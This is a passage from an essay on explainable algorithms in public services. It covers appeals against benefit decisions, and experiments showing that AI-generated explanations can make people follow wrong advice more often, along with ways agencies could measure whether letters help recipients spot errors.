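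This is weak evidence that conversation works better than text. The sample was small, 22 of the participants had degrees, and nobody could look back at the explanation during the tasks, whereas people who receive a letter can keep it. At least three of the five job-seekers were in the conversation group, and they may have engaged more because the subject affected them. Simplifying the model may not help either, since Bell and colleagues found that people understood readable models no better than opaque ones.

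Most of the participants' factual questions were about things the flowchart already showed. But they also asked whether women automatically got fewer points, what the employment agency intended with the algorithm, and why it compared everybody with young men who had a secondary education. No flowchart could answer those questions, because the participants were asking for a justification.

### Grounds for an appeal

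Many researchers say that explanations should help people contest decisions. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), few have spelled out what this would involve. To get a past decision changed, the woman with the care allowance needs evidence that she should have had one more point for mobility, not just the knowledge that the point would have prevented the cut. It can also help to know how uncertain the model was about her case, although that isn't really an explanation. If she was just below a threshold and the model was very unsure, an official should probably look at her case again.

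*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactual explanations, LIME and a related method called Anchors do not give people sufficient grounds to overturn a decision. These methods can show that a model gives strange results for cases similar to a person's, but not that the person's own result is wrong. Suppose a counterfactual shows that a man who gets €9,000 would get €10,000 if he could walk further. Something is wrong with the model, since a greater need should not bring less money, but €9,000 may still be the right amount for him and €10,000 too much for someone who can walk further.

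A court may not require claimants to show what the correct decision was. The claimants in Idaho won by showing that the tool used to set their budgets was unreliable, without showing what the correct budgets were. An explanation that reveals an error in the model could be the start of such a case.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) separates the question "Why this decision?" from "Was it correct?" and argues that people need rights to evidence to pursue the second. It draws on 168 legal cases from 19 jurisdictions, some of them about government benefits. But evidence is not always enough. In all six cases about online platforms, the claims failed on points of law even though the algorithm received full scrutiny.

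These papers analyse concepts and court cases, but do not test whether recipients who get a better letter win more appeals, or even notice more mistakes. The closest evidence is the testimony from Idaho, where a coordinator said that most of her clients could not read the notice. A clearer explanation would help those clients only if somebody went through it with them.

### When officials get wrong advice

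Explanations given to officials have often been used to win their support. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people in late 2016 who worked on machine learning for public agencies in five countries. The head of analytics at one tax agency got more support from colleagues when they were shown a model's logic. Another interviewee said people lost faith in a model if their favourite risk indicators were missing, without looking at how well it performed. A justice ministry modeller whose work allocated courses in prisons said staff might use a score only when it matched their intuition.

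One tax agency kept individual risk indicators from its own auditors in case they investigated the indicators instead of following the model's results. When a new model began refusing tax deductions that the agency had wrongly allowed in earlier years, many people called to complain. The agency responded by building a tool that gave its call-centre staff an explanation for each client. Veale and colleagues do not report whether these explanations helped anyone find a wrong refusal.

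Controlled experiments can show whether explanations improve decisions, and the most detailed numbers come from medicine. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students 15 cases each. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible treatments, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and divided the points again. About half of the students also saw the model's reasons. The advice was right 73 per cent of the time.

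When the advice was right, the reasons raised the average share given to the correct treatment from 87.4 to 93.7 per cent. When it was wrong, they lowered that share from 14.3 to 9.4 per cent. The overall effect was

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 percentage points.

The explanations helped on balance. If the advice had been right less than about 44 per cent of the time, the same two effects would have done more harm than good. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, which should increase the gain. But an agency can work this out only if it knows how often its model is right, and nobody knows that for personal budgets.

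The harm was greatest for students whose first answer had been correct. When the advice was wrong, they still gave the correct treatment 35.7 per cent on average if they saw only the advice, but 21.3 per cent if they also saw the reasons. These students had written down their own answer before seeing the model's advice, so asking officials to do the same would not fully protect them. Showing the model's uncertainty didn't help either. With advice such as "70 per cent B, 30 per cent A", the harm from wrong explanations was 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points when the advice named a single treatment.

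Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate the students thought the model was, based on how far they changed their minds. Explanations raised this figure almost as much when the advice was wrong (about 3 points) as when it was right (about 4 points). Khanna and colleagues think this is because language models write equally persuasive reasons whether the advice is right or wrong, and they suggest showing explanations only in some cases, such as when the model is very confident. An agency could do that on an official's screen, but it could not leave the reasons out of a recipient's letter where the law requires them.

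In an experiment on government decision-making, Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2022) found that algorithms helped people make more correct decisions. Explainable AI combined with experience seemed to help people spot the algorithms' wrong suggestions, although even experienced people missed some.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode wrong advice 40 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The margin of error is wide enough that explanations could have lowered that rate to about 31 per cent or raised it to about 44 per cent. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. People do have some ability to tell the difference. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change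 Your Mind?* (2025), they switched to the AI's answer 48 per cent of the time when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong, though an official who followed wrong advice that often would still be a poor safeguard.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 208 people judged factual claims using an AI verdict and source documents. Some also got a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, found that explanations did not change how often people followed wrong verdicts, although people said they had used the explanations. Almost everyone who got no explanation mentioned checking the documents.

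This result may be the most useful for public spending, because it suggests that access to the evidence can make up for a missing explanation. The staff who cut the humanities grants had ChatGPT's reasons but not the applications. An official can check a fact against the full file but not against a SHAP chart alone, and LIME might have ranked the same inputs differently.

### Measuring more than satisfaction

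Satisfaction is a poor measure of how good an explanation is if empty reasons and lucky results both increase it. Suppose an agency tests two letters on 1,000 people each, and knows that it has paid 100 people in each group the wrong amount. The first letter gets an average rating of 5.5 out of 7, and 10 of the 100 people report the mistake. The second gets 5.0, and 60 people report it. Choosing the letter with the higher satisfaction rating would leave 50 more mistakes unreported.

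The agency should also count unnecessary appeals, because a letter that persuaded everyone to appeal would catch every mistake but overwhelm the reviewers. If 90 of the 900 people with correct amounts appealed after the second letter, 60 of the 150 appeals would be justified, which seems acceptable given that most of the mistakes would be found. The agency could test officials in a similar way by putting some files with known errors among their ordinary work, then counting how many errors they corrected and how many correct amounts they changed.

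Very few studies have tested explanations on people affected by a real decision. Most participants were students or members of online panels judging an invented case. A study by Schmude and colleagues included five job-seekers and five employment service workers, but the algorithm had never been used to make decisions about them. Experiments with legislators or auditors seem to be even rarer. Real recipients might read more carefully because the money is theirs, or less carefully because they are ill, worried or used to official letters they can't follow.

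Some agencies already have most of what they would need to test whether a more detailed letter helps people spot errors. Services Australia, for example, already works out what each pensioner in its sample checks should have received. In a future round, it could first send half of the sample its usual letter and the other half a letter listing the savings and income on file, and see which group reported more of the errors. It would then correct all the errors, including any that pensioners had missed.
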